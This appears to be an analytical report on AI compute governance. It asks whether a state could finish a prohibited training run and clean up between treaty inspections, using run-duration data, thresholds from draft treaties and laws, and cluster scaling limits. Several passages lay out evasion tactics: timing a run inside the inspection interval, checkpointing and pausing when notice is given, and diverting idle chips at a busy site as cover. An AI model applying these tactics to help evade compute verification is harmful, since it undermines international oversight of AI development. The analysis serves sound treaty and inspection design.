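# Could a prohibited AI training run be finished and cleaned up between treaty inspections?

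## The question and the terms it needs

If a treaty capped the size of AI training runs and inspectors visited each data center every few months, what would stop a state from finishing a forbidden run in the weeks between two visits? Inspectors who count missiles can usually expect to find them still there on the next visit, but a training run is an activity. Once it ends, the chips go back to other work, and the product is a file that fits on a few disks.

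No treaty of this kind is in force, but researchers have drafted some, and two laws already classify AI models by the amount of computation used to train them. The comparison between training runs and inspections can therefore start from existing figures.

### What a training run is

A current AI model is a large mathematical function whose behavior depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these parameters through a repeated cycle. In each cycle, chips process a new batch of data, compute the model's output, measure how far it is from the target, calculate how much each parameter contributed to the error, and adjust every parameter slightly to reduce it. A training run is one continuous series of these cycles, and a large run has many thousands of them.

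Nearly all of the work consists of multiplications and additions. One such operation on a chip is a FLOP (a floating-point operation), and the size of a run is its total number of FLOP. For a language model there is a common rule of thumb:

run size ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the word fragments that make up the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Two of them (one multiplication and one addition) compute the output, and about four more calculate how the parameter affected the error. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6×10^24 FLOP. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count.

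Speed is a separate quantity, which engineers measure in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. The usual yardstick is Nvidia's H100, a chip for data centers that performs about 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. A cluster of mixed chips with the computing power of 1,000 H100s has 1,000 H100-equivalents. No cluster reaches its peak speed in practice, because chips wait for data and for one another, and some break down. The share of peak speed that goes into useful training work is the utilization. Run duration, the calendar time from the start of a run to its end, follows from a division:

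run duration = run size ÷ (number of chips × speed per chip × utilization)

The division also explains why large runs need so many chips. A single H100 at 50% utilization would need about 63 years for 10^24 FLOP. Finishing the same run in 30 days takes about 770 chips, and a run 100 times larger takes about 77,000. The chips have to exchange results at every step of the cycle, so developers normally put them in one place and join them with very fast links. Decentralized training instead shares one run among computers at many places, over ordinary or long-distance networks.

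The worked example, called the reference site, has 100,000 H100-equivalents at 50% utilization and delivers 5×10^19 FLOP/s of useful work.

Developers train a model in stages, some of which are easier for an inspector to recognize than others. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, in one long computation that keeps thousands of chips tightly synchronized. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller, selected set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the training makes the high-scoring behavior more likely. Much of the computing goes into generating the attempts, which is the same kind of work as answering customers' requests (inference). Reinforcement learning therefore looks more like ordinary service than pretraining does, and it is easier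 to pause or spread out.

Developers also run many smaller experiments before they commit to the real thing. "Training run" on its own means the final pretraining run.

### What a treaty would limit

A threshold is the run size, in FLOP, above which a treaty would ban or restrict training. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, published a draft agreement with two thresholds. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Smaller runs would need neither. The draft also bars anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s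 cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. At 50% utilization they would take about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP, which helps explain why the chip limit is so low.

A related treaty text on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes the procedure in more detail. Under its Article IV, a state must report a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP before it begins, and hand over the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP. If the treaty's agency does not respond within 30 days, the run counts as approved, unless the agency gives notice that it needs longer. The agency may ask for checkpoints (saved copies of the model's parameters) during the run and may order a pause. Post-training, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, has a lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP. Without a separate ceiling, someone could improve an existing model a great deal without starting a large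 pretraining run.

Two laws set higher thresholds, but neither prohibits training runs above them. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP. Its provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires developers of models above 10^26 FLOP to publish safety information and report critical incidents. Both laws count more than a single pretraining run. The EU figure is cumulative, and California's includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

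| Threshold | Source | Consequence | Time at the reference site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Scher and colleagues | approval and monitoring | 200 seconds |
| 10^24 FLOP | Scher and colleagues | ban | 5.6 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | duties for the provider | 2.3 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | California's SB 53 | duties for the developer | 23 days |

The last column is the run size divided by 5×10^19 FLOP/s. It assumes that all 100,000 chips can work on the run at once, which is doubtful for the smallest sizes, so the top rows are lower bounds. Even so, a run forbidden under the MIRI draft could take only hours at a site of this size. The agency in *Article IV* would have 30 days to review the paperwork for a legal run.

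Scher and colleagues set their threshold low because nobody knows at what scale training produces dangerous abilities. They add that better algorithms and data keep raising what a run of a given size can achieve. By their figures, two models that were already near the frontier in 2025 lie only a little above the threshold: DeepSeek-R1 at about 4×10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5×10^24. But run duration falls in proportion to run size, so each cut to the threshold also shortens the shortest forbidden run and makes it harder to catch in progress. This matters less if a violator wants a model far better than the treaty allows, as a state that takes the risk of cheating probably does. It would then train well past the threshold, perhaps at 10^26 FLOP or more, which would lengthen the run to weeks.

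### The timing test

A finished run leaves traces on site, such as checkpoints, logs, copies of the data, and perhaps an unusual arrangement of cables. Cleanup time is the time needed to remove the traces an inspector could find there. The exposure window, the period in which an effective visit would find the run, is run duration plus cleanup time.

The inspection interval is the time between one visit to a site and the next. Notice time is the time between the announcement of a visit and when inspectors get access. A declared site is a data center that its owner has reported to the treaty body and opened to inspection.

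The test for scheduled visits is then simple:

a run can escape if run duration + cleanup time < inspection interval

Suppose the reference site trains a model with 10^26 FLOP and, for illustration, that cleanup takes a week. The exposure window is then about 30 days. If inspectors come every 90 days, a state that starts as soon as they leave can finish about two months before the next visit. If they come every 25 days, at least one visit falls inside the window whatever day the run begins.

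Advance notice can let operators hide a run even when an inspection falls in the middle of it. With a week's warning, the operators in this example could stop the run, save a checkpoint elsewhere, clean up, and resume from the checkpoint after the inspectors leave. The run would finish late, but the inspectors would not have seen it. An inspection during the run is therefore effective only if the notice time is shorter than the cleanup time.

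The test also makes three assumptions. The first is that inspectors would recognize a prohibited run if they saw one. They might not at a site that is also allowed to train smaller models, because chips perform the same operations in legal and illegal runs and only the total differs. The second is that the run takes place at a declared site. Finding hidden sites is a separate problem, for which Scher and colleagues would use supply-chain tracking, monitoring of power consumption, intelligence work and whistleblowers. The third is that no evidence survives the cleanup. The MIRI draft does not depend on intervals between inspections, because it gives inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips.

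### Where things stand

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement centered on the United States and China, and they concede that the political will for it does not yet exist. The two governments have begun to talk about AI, but on a much smaller scale.

The United States and China held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026. Chinese vice premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it as part of their trade talks, according to the Chinese commerce ministry statement in *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, a report by China's state broadcaster (央视新闻). Later that month, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington. Their governments announced a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI ("super intelligence" in the American version, the Trump administration's term for AI) and a channel for communication about AI incidents. The next exchange was due by November, according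 to the White House text, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces alongside the Chinese one.

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear what would count as an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the U.S. broadcaster Voice of America that a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. He added that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report such events. Such rules would fall far short of letting foreign inspectors into a data center.

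The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent had expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, alongside the direct channel for serious incidents. China's account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, which says Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control.

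Bessent reported the most concrete result a day later, when he told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains that agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

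The summit came before the round of AI dialogue promised in the September announcement. The two sides set that round for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on the website of Taiwan's United Daily News (聯合新聞網), and their teams prepared the agenda and participant list through the same trade channel as before. None of these accounts mentions a limit on training or an inspection.

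## How long frontier training runs have lasted

Few developers publish how long a final training run took, but the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives enough detail to calculate it. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, pretrained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for the Chinese market. The report lists 2.664 million chip-hours for pretraining, which is 54 days on 2,048 chips.

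Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B lasted longer than the 54 days given in some papers, including *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's own paper, gives 54 days as the length of a "snapshot period" of pretraining, not of the whole run. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) puts the model's total at 30.84 million chip-hours, which would take 78 days if all 16,384 H100s ran without a break. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI training, lists 89 days.

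The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, is unusually open about its Olmo models. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that pretraining Olmo 3 32B took about 47 days, using 512 H100s for the first nine and a half days and 1,024 after that.

For closed models, outsiders have to rely on leaks and press estimates. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s, the predecessor of the H100, for 90 to 100 days. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes those figures to leaked data analyzed by the research firm SemiAnalysis. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 after its largest training run so far, which used more than 100,000 chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) gives a duration of 90 to 120 days but names no source for it. It also estimates the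 cost at $500 million to $1 billion, which is the duration multiplied by the number of chips and a price of $2.50 to $3.50 per chip-hour, so the cost cannot confirm the duration.

The table compares these runs with others from Epoch AI's list. Useful speed is run size divided by duration, so it is lower than the chips' peak speed. Most of the run sizes come from Epoch AI. The DeepSeek-V3 size is the developer's own figure, as repeated in Rahman (2026), *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* The Olmo size comes from the rule of thumb (6 × 32 billion parameters × 5.5 trillion tokens).

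| Model | FLOP | Chips | Days | Useful speed (FLOP/s) | Where the duration comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 3.1×10^23 | – | 15 | 2.4×10^17 | estimate, Epoch AI |
| PaLM (Google, 2022) | 2.5×10^24 | – | 64 | 4.5×10^17 | estimate, Epoch AI |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | 2.1×10^25 | about 25,000 A100s | 90–100 | 2.6×10^18 | leak, Transformer |
| Falcon-180B (Technology Innovation Institute, 2023) | 3.8×10^24 | – | 180 | 2.4×10^17 | estimate, Epoch AI |
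| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google, 2023) | 5.0×10^25 | – | 100 | 5.8×10^18 | estimate, Epoch AI |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 3.8×10^25 | 16,384 H100s | 78–89 | about 5×10^18 | chip-hours, *Rethinking LLM Advancement*; estimate, Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek, 2024) | 3.3×10^24 | 2,048 H800s | 54 | 7.1×10^17 | disclosed, *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* |
| Grok 3 (xAI, 2025) | 3.5×10^26 | – | 90 | 4.5×10^19 | estimate, Epoch AI |
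| EXAONE 4.0 32B (LG, 2025) | 2.7×10^24 | – | 133 | 2.3×10^17 | estimate, Epoch AI |
| Olmo 3 32B (Allen Institute for AI, 2025) | 1.1×10^24 | 1,024 H100s | 47 | 2.6×10^17 | disclosed, *Olmo 3* |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, 2026) | – | over 100,000 | 90–120 | – | press figure, Infobae |

The computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, and most of the growth has come from more and faster chips. Training Grok 3 took about 1,100 times as many FLOP as training GPT-3 but only six times as many days, because Grok 3's cluster did useful work nearly 190 times faster. That cluster's average speed was close to the 5×10^19 FLOP/s of the reference site, so the reference site is realistic for early 2025.

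Small runs can take as long as large ones. EXAONE 4.0 took 133 days, though it used less than a hundredth of Grok 3's FLOP. Olmo 3 32B took 47 days and used barely more than 10^24 FLOP, the level at which the MIRI draft would ban training. According to the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), the Barcelona Supercomputing Center trained its 2-billion-parameter model for 36 days and its 7-billion-parameter model for 49 days, and expected a 40-billion-parameter version to take about 215 days. Developers like these use few chips, so a violator with more could finish sooner.

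The 50% utilization assumed for the reference site is higher than two of the disclosed runs achieved. Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 both got about 3.4×10^14 FLOP/s of useful work out of each chip, or roughly 35% of an H100's peak. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* reports that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, reached 55% on 12,288 chips with its MegaScale training system, so 50% is attainable, but it is a good result. At 35%, a run of 10^26 FLOP at the reference site would take 33 days instead of 23.

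Large training runs often stop and restart. Meta's engineers reported that Llama's training was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Of these interruptions, 419 were unplanned, or about one every three hours, and the engineers attributed about 78% of the unplanned ones to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Automated systems handled nearly all of them, and only three needed significant manual work. ByteDance kept a cluster of 9,600 chips training for 97% of the time over three months, despite more than 38,000 detected failures. An operator could therefore pause a run before inspectors arrive by using a procedure that the training software already performs every few hours.

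### Pretraining and the work around it

The final run accounts for a small part of the computing used to develop a new model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated its share at three companies. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and about a tenth of that went to the final runs of models it released. The shares were 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two Chinese companies that published their spending when they went public in January 2026. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, generating artificial training data, and models that the companies never released.

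Denain and Wu's percentages include post-training in the final run, so the share of pretraining alone is smaller. But they are percentages of spending, and experiments leave chips idle more often than a final run does, so final runs would have a larger share of FLOP.

Inspectors cannot count on a long, visible period of experiments to warn them of a prohibited run, even though the months of preparation last much longer than the run itself and involve far more people and computing. The MIRI draft leaves runs below 10^22 FLOP unregulated, so a state could test many ideas legally. It could also skip much of the work by copying what others have found. Denain and Wu suggest that companies behind the frontier should need fewer experiments for this reason, and would then spend a larger share of their computing on final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction and Z.ai does not, so the evidence is inconclusive.

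The time spent after pretraining varies even more. DeepSeek's engineers spent 119,000 chip-hours on extending the length of text that V3 could handle and only 5,000 on post-training, which is two and a half hours on their cluster. The Allen Institute took about nine days to post-train Olmo 3 32B, partly because its engineers ran each stage several times with different settings and partly because the cluster was unstable. They then continued their best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 chips.

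That extra run shows that ordinary post-training can come close to a treaty limit. It took about 113,000 chip-hours. If reinforcement learning uses 5% to 20% of a chip's peak speed, as Denain and Wu assume, the run used between 2×10^22 and 8×10^22 FLOP. MIRI's proposal caps post-training at 10^23 FLOP. Without reliable utilization records, an inspector would find it hard to tell whether such a run had exceeded the cap.

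Reinforcement learning also has no obvious end. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, after a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. It held back certain larger reinforcement learning runs for longer. These were meant for future versions of Astra, and OpenAI restarted a big one on August 28. Astra came out less than a week later, when training for the next version had already begun. OpenAI could stop and resume that training as it chose.

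The final pretraining run is the stage that inspectors most need to catch. It occupies the most tightly linked chips for the longest unbroken period, and the later stages depend on the model it produces. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* argues that pretraining creates a model's general abilities and that fine-tuning or reinforcement learning mostly draws them out, though it concedes that new algorithms can blur the line between the stages. Inspectors who find the later work may still learn that a violation took place, but by then the violator already has the pretrained model.

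### The growth in durations

Training runs have become longer over time, though the growth rate depends on which models are counted. Epoch AI looked at language models published since 2020 that were among the five largest by training computation when they appeared. A log-linear regression on the 38 models for which it had durations found that they grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year (90% interval 1.3 to 1.5), so durations would double roughly every two years. In Epoch AI's longer series, which covers notable models of all kinds since 2010, durations grew by a factor of only 1.2 a year. That series includes many small systems, such as a 2025 weather model that took three days to train.

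The 1.4-fold trend does not seem to describe the largest runs since 2023. Six models on Epoch AI's list took more than 10^25 FLOP to train: GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Mistral Large, Nemotron-4 340B, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Each trained for 89 to 104 days. Training compute grew about 17-fold from GPT-4, released in March 2023, to Grok 3, released in February 2025, while duration stayed at around three months. Much of the measured growth in duration probably comes from the years before GPT-4, when runs lengthened from a few weeks to three months.

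The list stops in July 2025. Epoch AI projected that training runs would reach 8.6 months in May 2027 if they kept lengthening by 1.4 times a year, which implies about seven months for a frontier model published in September 2026. Infobae's figure for Astra, 90 to 120 days, is about half that. Astra is only one model, and Infobae's figure has no named source, so the trend may still hold for runs that nobody has described. The available evidence points to a plateau at three to four months.

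According to Transformer, pretraining runs stopped growing for a while because companies had to wait for new data centers and found more efficient ways to turn computing into better performance. They could have made up for the shortage of chips by training for longer, but they apparently preferred waiting and improving efficiency to a run of six or nine months. The next step may again be more chips. Infobae reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, expects OpenAI's next model to take 400,000, but he did not say how long the run would last.

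### Why runs do not keep getting longer

A developer who trains for a very long time is stuck with old methods, and usually old chips, while competitors can start later with better ones. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) turned this into a formula in *The longest training run*.

Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and wants as much training computation as possible by a deadline D. If it buys its chips and starts at time S, the run lasts D − S. Chip performance per dollar grows at a continuous yearly rate g, so each dollar spent at time S buys a speed of H₀·e^(gS), where H₀ is the performance per dollar at the outset. The total computation per dollar is speed times duration:

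F(S) = H₀·e^(gS) × (D − S)

Starting later raises the first factor and lowers the second. The best starting time is where the derivative is zero:

dF/dS = H₀·e^(gS) × [g(D − S) − 1] = 0

so D − S = 1/g

The same result follows without calculus. If a run would last L years, delaying it by one day takes away a fraction of its training time proportional to 1/L and increases its speed by an amount proportional to g. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as L is greater than 1/g.

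Better algorithms and larger budgets reward waiting in the same way, because a later start also gets more out of each operation and has more money to spend. The three effects multiply, so their logarithmic growth rates add up:

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

Here T is the longest run worth doing, g_H is the growth rate of chip performance per dollar, g_S is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency (software), and g_I is the growth rate of spending (investment). Each rate is the natural logarithm of a yearly growth factor. For example, if algorithms become three times as efficient every year, g_S = ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

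| Estimate | g_H | g_S | g_I | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sevilla and colleagues, chips only | 0.28 | – | – | 3.6 years |
| Sevilla and colleagues, chips and algorithms | 0.28 | 0.54 | – | 1.2 years |
| Sevilla and colleagues, all three | 0.28 | 0.54 | 1.03 | 6.5 months |
| Epoch AI's update, chips and algorithms | 0.30 | 1.10 | – | 8.6 months |
| Rahman, all three at today's rates | 0.31 | 1.10 | 1.25 | 4.5 months |
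| Rahman, all three under a treaty | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.03 | 740 days |

The 2022 article's headline estimate, that large runs would probably last less than 14 to 15 months, assumes that both chips and algorithms keep improving. Epoch AI's later estimate is 8.6 months, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2. The interval is wide mainly because the rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. Epoch AI puts it at threefold a year, with a range from twofold to sixfold. Using the newer figure for chips on Epoch AI's current dashboard, a 1.49-fold yearly gain in performance per dollar, lowers the estimate only slightly, to about 8 months. Epoch AI expected actual durations to reach the limit in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If durations have leveled off at three to four months, they will not reach it that soon.

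The gap between 8.6 and 4.5 months comes almost entirely from the treatment of spending. Rahman counts growth in spending as a reason to wait. Epoch AI leaves it out because a developer can add newly bought chips during a run. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues modeled this case more carefully, with new money buying chips during the run but the training algorithm fixed from the start. Their equation gives 10.2 months with the 2022 growth rates, and about 6.4 months if each year chips improve 1.35-fold, algorithms improve threefold and spending grows 3.5-fold.

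The formula fits real developers' decisions poorly. A student project that Epoch's researchers mentored in 2023 compared it with 95 past runs. The chips used in those runs were two and a half years old on average, although the formula assumes that developers buy the best chips available at the start. The formula also predicts that, among runs of the same year, longer ones used less efficient chips. The project found this pattern only in 2016, a year with four runs in the data. Chips improve in jumps every year or two, so waiting a few months often doesn't get a developer better ones. Developers also keep their chips after a run ends, so a single model does not have to repay their full price. Open-source researchers who answered the project's questions said they did not plan their runs this way.

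The formula has done better as an upper limit. The longest run in that dataset lasted six months, which exceeded only the shortest of the limits proposed at the time, the one that accounted for spending. Falcon-180B, at 180 days the longest run of any language model on Epoch AI's list, also exceeds Rahman's 4.5 months. Sevilla and colleagues expected their figures to be too high for most developers, because uncertainty about the future discourages long commitments, and hardware failures and bugs can force a team to discard a half-finished run. They also noted that the formula does not fit a developer who rents a small part of a large stock of chips. Such a developer does best to wait until shortly before the deadline and then train very briefly on a great many of them.

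### Durations under a treaty

A treaty that worked would lower all three growth rates. MIRI's draft is meant to stop progress in chips and algorithms altogether, but Rahman, who works at MIRI, considers a partial slowdown more realistic. After corresponding with the people who wrote the draft, he assumed that chips would improve by 6% a year and algorithms by 50%, and that spending would grow by 3%. The natural logarithms of these growth factors (1.06, 1.5 and 1.03) add up to 0.49, and dividing 1 by the unrounded sum gives about two years, or 740 days.

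Algorithms account for more than four-fifths of that sum, so the estimate depends mostly on how well a treaty restrains research. Algorithms are hard to control because researchers can share them as papers or files. If chips and spending slowed as Rahman assumes, the limit would be about ten months if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, and more than eleven years if they stopped improving.

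Within this range, a treaty removes most of the usual reasons to hurry. A company that trained a model for two years today would lose customers in the meantime and finish well behind its competitors. If the field barely moves, a model trained on a two-year-old recipe is still close to the best available. A longer run also needs less hardware. At 50% utilization, a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 3,100 H100-equivalents to finish in 740 days, compared with the 100,000 that the reference site would use to finish it in 23 days.

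Inspections give a violator a new reason to finish quickly. At a declared site inspected every 90 days, a 740-day run would have to go undetected through eight visits. A state with a large cluster could avoid most of that risk by using all of its chips at once, while a state that has few chips or trains at a hidden site would gain more from a slow run. Therefore, 740 days is the longest run that would make sense for a violator, and a treaty body that based its inspection interval on that figure would miss faster runs.

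## How larger clusters shorten a run of fixed size

Frontier developers usually choose a training run's duration first. A company with 100,000 chips plans to train for about three months, then picks a model and a dataset large enough to keep the chips busy for that long. With twice as many chips, it would probably train a bigger model for about the same time. A violator who wants a model of a particular size can instead use every available chip to finish as quickly as the hardware allows. The run can then be far shorter than any a company would choose.

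### The duration formula

The minimum follows from the division that opened the comparison:

duration = FLOP ÷ (chips × speed per chip × utilization)

Using the wrong duration for Llama 3.1 405B's training run overstates its utilization. At peak speed, Meta's 16,384 H100s could perform 7.6×10^25 FLOP in 54 days, twice the size of the run, which implies 50% utilization. But the full run took 78 to 89 days, so utilization was only 30% to 34%. The 50% assumed for the reference site is therefore generous to a violator.

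On a test that uses DeepSeek-V3, NVIDIA reports 1.65×10^15 FLOP/s from its newer GB300 chip, nearly five times the useful work per chip that Meta and DeepSeek got in 2024. Some of the gain comes from software, since the same chip reached only 1.30×10^15 FLOP/s three months earlier. At the higher speed, DeepSeek's 54-day run on 2,048 chips would take about 11 days on the same number of GB300s.

### Durations at sites of different sizes

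The largest data centers are now larger than the reference site. The largest had 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 and 300,000 by June 2025, and the record has doubled every seven months on average, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the three largest sites in November 2026 as New Carlisle, which Amazon operates for Anthropic, with about 1,037 megawatts for computing equipment; Colossus 2, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX, with 946; and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with 824.

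Power is only a rough guide to speed, but Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*, an article on a German hardware site, gives the chip counts at Colossus 2 as 110,000 GB200s and 440,000 GB300s. Both types perform about 2.5×10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, so the site has roughly 1.4 million H100-equivalents, 14 times as many as the reference site. This agrees fairly well with the figure of about 1.5 million for the largest site in November 2026 that comes from extending Epoch AI's seven-month doubling from June 2025.

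Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the useful speed of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta at about 3×10^20 FLOP/s. That figure assumes 30% utilization and training with 8-bit numbers. Chips of this kind process 16-bit numbers about half as fast, so a 16-bit run of the same size would take about twice as long.

The table shows how long four run sizes would take. Each time is the run size divided by useful speed, not a measurement, and assumes that every chip can work on the run without loss from coordination. The Colossus 2 column uses 50% utilization.

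| Run size (FLOP) | Reference site | A tenth of the reference site | Fairwater Atlanta | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 5.6 hours | 2.3 days | 56 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 10^25 | 2.3 days | 23 days | 9.3 hours | 4 hours |
| 10^26 | 23 days | 231 days | 3.9 days | 1.7 days |
| 5×10^26 | 116 days | 3.2 years | 19 days | 8.4 days |

A state might divert only part of a site and keep serving customers with the rest as cover. Using a tenth of the chips makes every run ten times as long, which rules out the largest runs at the reference site but not the small ones. This slowdown matters less at the newest sites. A tenth of Colossus 2 is faster than the whole reference site and would finish a 10^26 FLOP run in 17 days.

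The 99 data centers that Epoch AI tracks typically draw an average of 60% to 80% of their power capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. If much of the unused capacity consists of idle chips, an operator could divert a tenth of a site's chips without taking any from legal work.

### Why the speed-up falls short

Using ten times as many chips makes a run less than ten times as fast. The best public evidence comes from MLPerf Training, a set of speed tests the industry consortium MLCommons organizes. Companies submit the time their systems take to train a given model to a set quality. The latest round, v6.1, came out in November 2026, and its largest test uses DeepSeek-V3.

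The table below shows how well the chips scaled on that test. Efficiency is the speed-up divided by the growth in the number of chips, so perfect scaling is 100%. The June figures come from the cloud company CoreWeave's statement in MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026). The November times come from Hardwareluxx, except the one for 1,024 GB300s, which comes from NVIDIA (2026).

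| Chip | Round | Chips | Minutes | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin (Nvidia's newest) | November 2026 | 256 → 1,024 | 16.12 → 4.14 | 97% |
| GB300 | June 2026 | 2,048 → 4,096 | 5.54 → 3.09 | 90% |
| GB300 | June 2026 | 4,096 → 8,192 | 3.09 → 2.02 | 76% |
| GB300 | November 2026 | 1,024 → 10,240 | 8.03 → 1.38 | 58% |

Training speed rises almost in proportion to the number of chips up to about a thousand, and less than proportionally after that. In the November round, using 25% more GB300s (10,240 instead of 8,192) made the test only 11% faster. Google reports 96% scaling efficiency for up to 4,096 of its Ironwood chips, and its run on 8,192 took 1.70 minutes.

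These tests time a benchmark, not a full training run. MLCommons (2026) notes that the DeepSeek-V3 test covers only a small part of one. It starts from an already trained model and stops when the model reaches a target score. At NVIDIA's reported speed, 8,192 GB300s could process at most about 6.3 billion tokens in two minutes, less than a two-thousandth of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used. The test for Llama 3.1 405B starts from Meta's finished model. MLCommons says its engineers had to replace the model's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, so that the model would have something left to learn. NVIDIA's benchmark times therefore do not establish its claim that its systems let companies compress months of training into "minutes or hours".

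#### Updates and batch size

Each update to the parameters needs the result of the one before. More chips can shorten an update, but they cannot carry out two successive updates at once. This gives a second way to write the duration:

duration = number of updates × time per update

Each update uses one batch of text. DeepSeek-V3's batches held up to about 63 million tokens, so Epoch AI estimates that its training took roughly 235,000 updates, though the real number was higher because DeepSeek began with smaller batches. At 235,000 updates, the 54-day run averaged about 20 seconds per update. To finish the same run in 18 hours at the reference site's speed, each update would have to take 0.28 seconds.

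No public result shows updates that fast for a model of this size. NVIDIA's benchmark speed implies about 1.2 seconds per update on 8,192 GB300s, before scaling losses, and the November round was about a quarter faster. If one second is a realistic minimum, DeepSeek-V3's 235,000 updates would take at least 2.7 days, however many chips it used. A run of 10^24 FLOP with the same model and batch size would have about 72,000 updates and take at least 20 hours, compared with 5.6 hours in the table.

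A larger batch helps up to a point, because it gives more chips work in each update and reduces the number of updates needed. The chips average the correction to each parameter over the whole batch, and a larger batch makes that average more accurate. Once the average is accurate enough, more text hardly improves it. Doubling the batch then cuts the number of updates by far less than half, and much of the extra computing is wasted.

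Using a single rack of GB300s, the server maker HPE showed how an oversized batch slows training. Its first attempt at the Llama test took 475 minutes. Shortening the warm-up phase, in which the size of the updates gradually increases, cut the time to 158 minutes, and reducing the batch size as well cut it to 50. With the smaller batch, the rack reached the same quality with about a third of the work. The saving may differ in a full run, since the test begins with a finished model, but any run that uses very large batches to keep more chips busy faces the same trade-off.

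Larger training runs can use somewhat larger batches. Epoch AI assumes that the useful batch size grows with the 0.3 power of the amount of text, so ten times as much text allows a batch only twice as large. Developers usually increase the size of the model and the amount of text in proportion. Under these assumptions, a run of 10^26 FLOP, 30 times the size of DeepSeek-V3's, would use 5.5 times as much text and need about 775,000 updates.

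At one second per update, such a run would take nine days. The 1.7 days for Colossus 2 in the table would require an update every fifth of a second, while the reference site's 23 days allow 2.6 seconds per update, well above the one-second minimum. That minimum is only a rough guess, and a state with chips to spare could accept some waste to finish faster. Still, the shortest durations at the largest sites are probably several times too short.

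#### Communication

When more chips share the same batch, each has less to compute between exchanges of results, but the exchanges do not shrink as quickly. Models like DeepSeek-V3 make this worse because they contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few chosen for that token. In MLCommons' version, the experts of a single layer are spread across 64 chips, so the chips constantly send tokens to one another.

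According to NVIDIA, the traffic between chips comes in bursts that collide on shared links. Small variations in timing also build up once a cluster has more than about 2,000 chips, because every chip waits for the slowest. Engineers hide much of the delay by having the chips compute on one batch while exchanging data for another.

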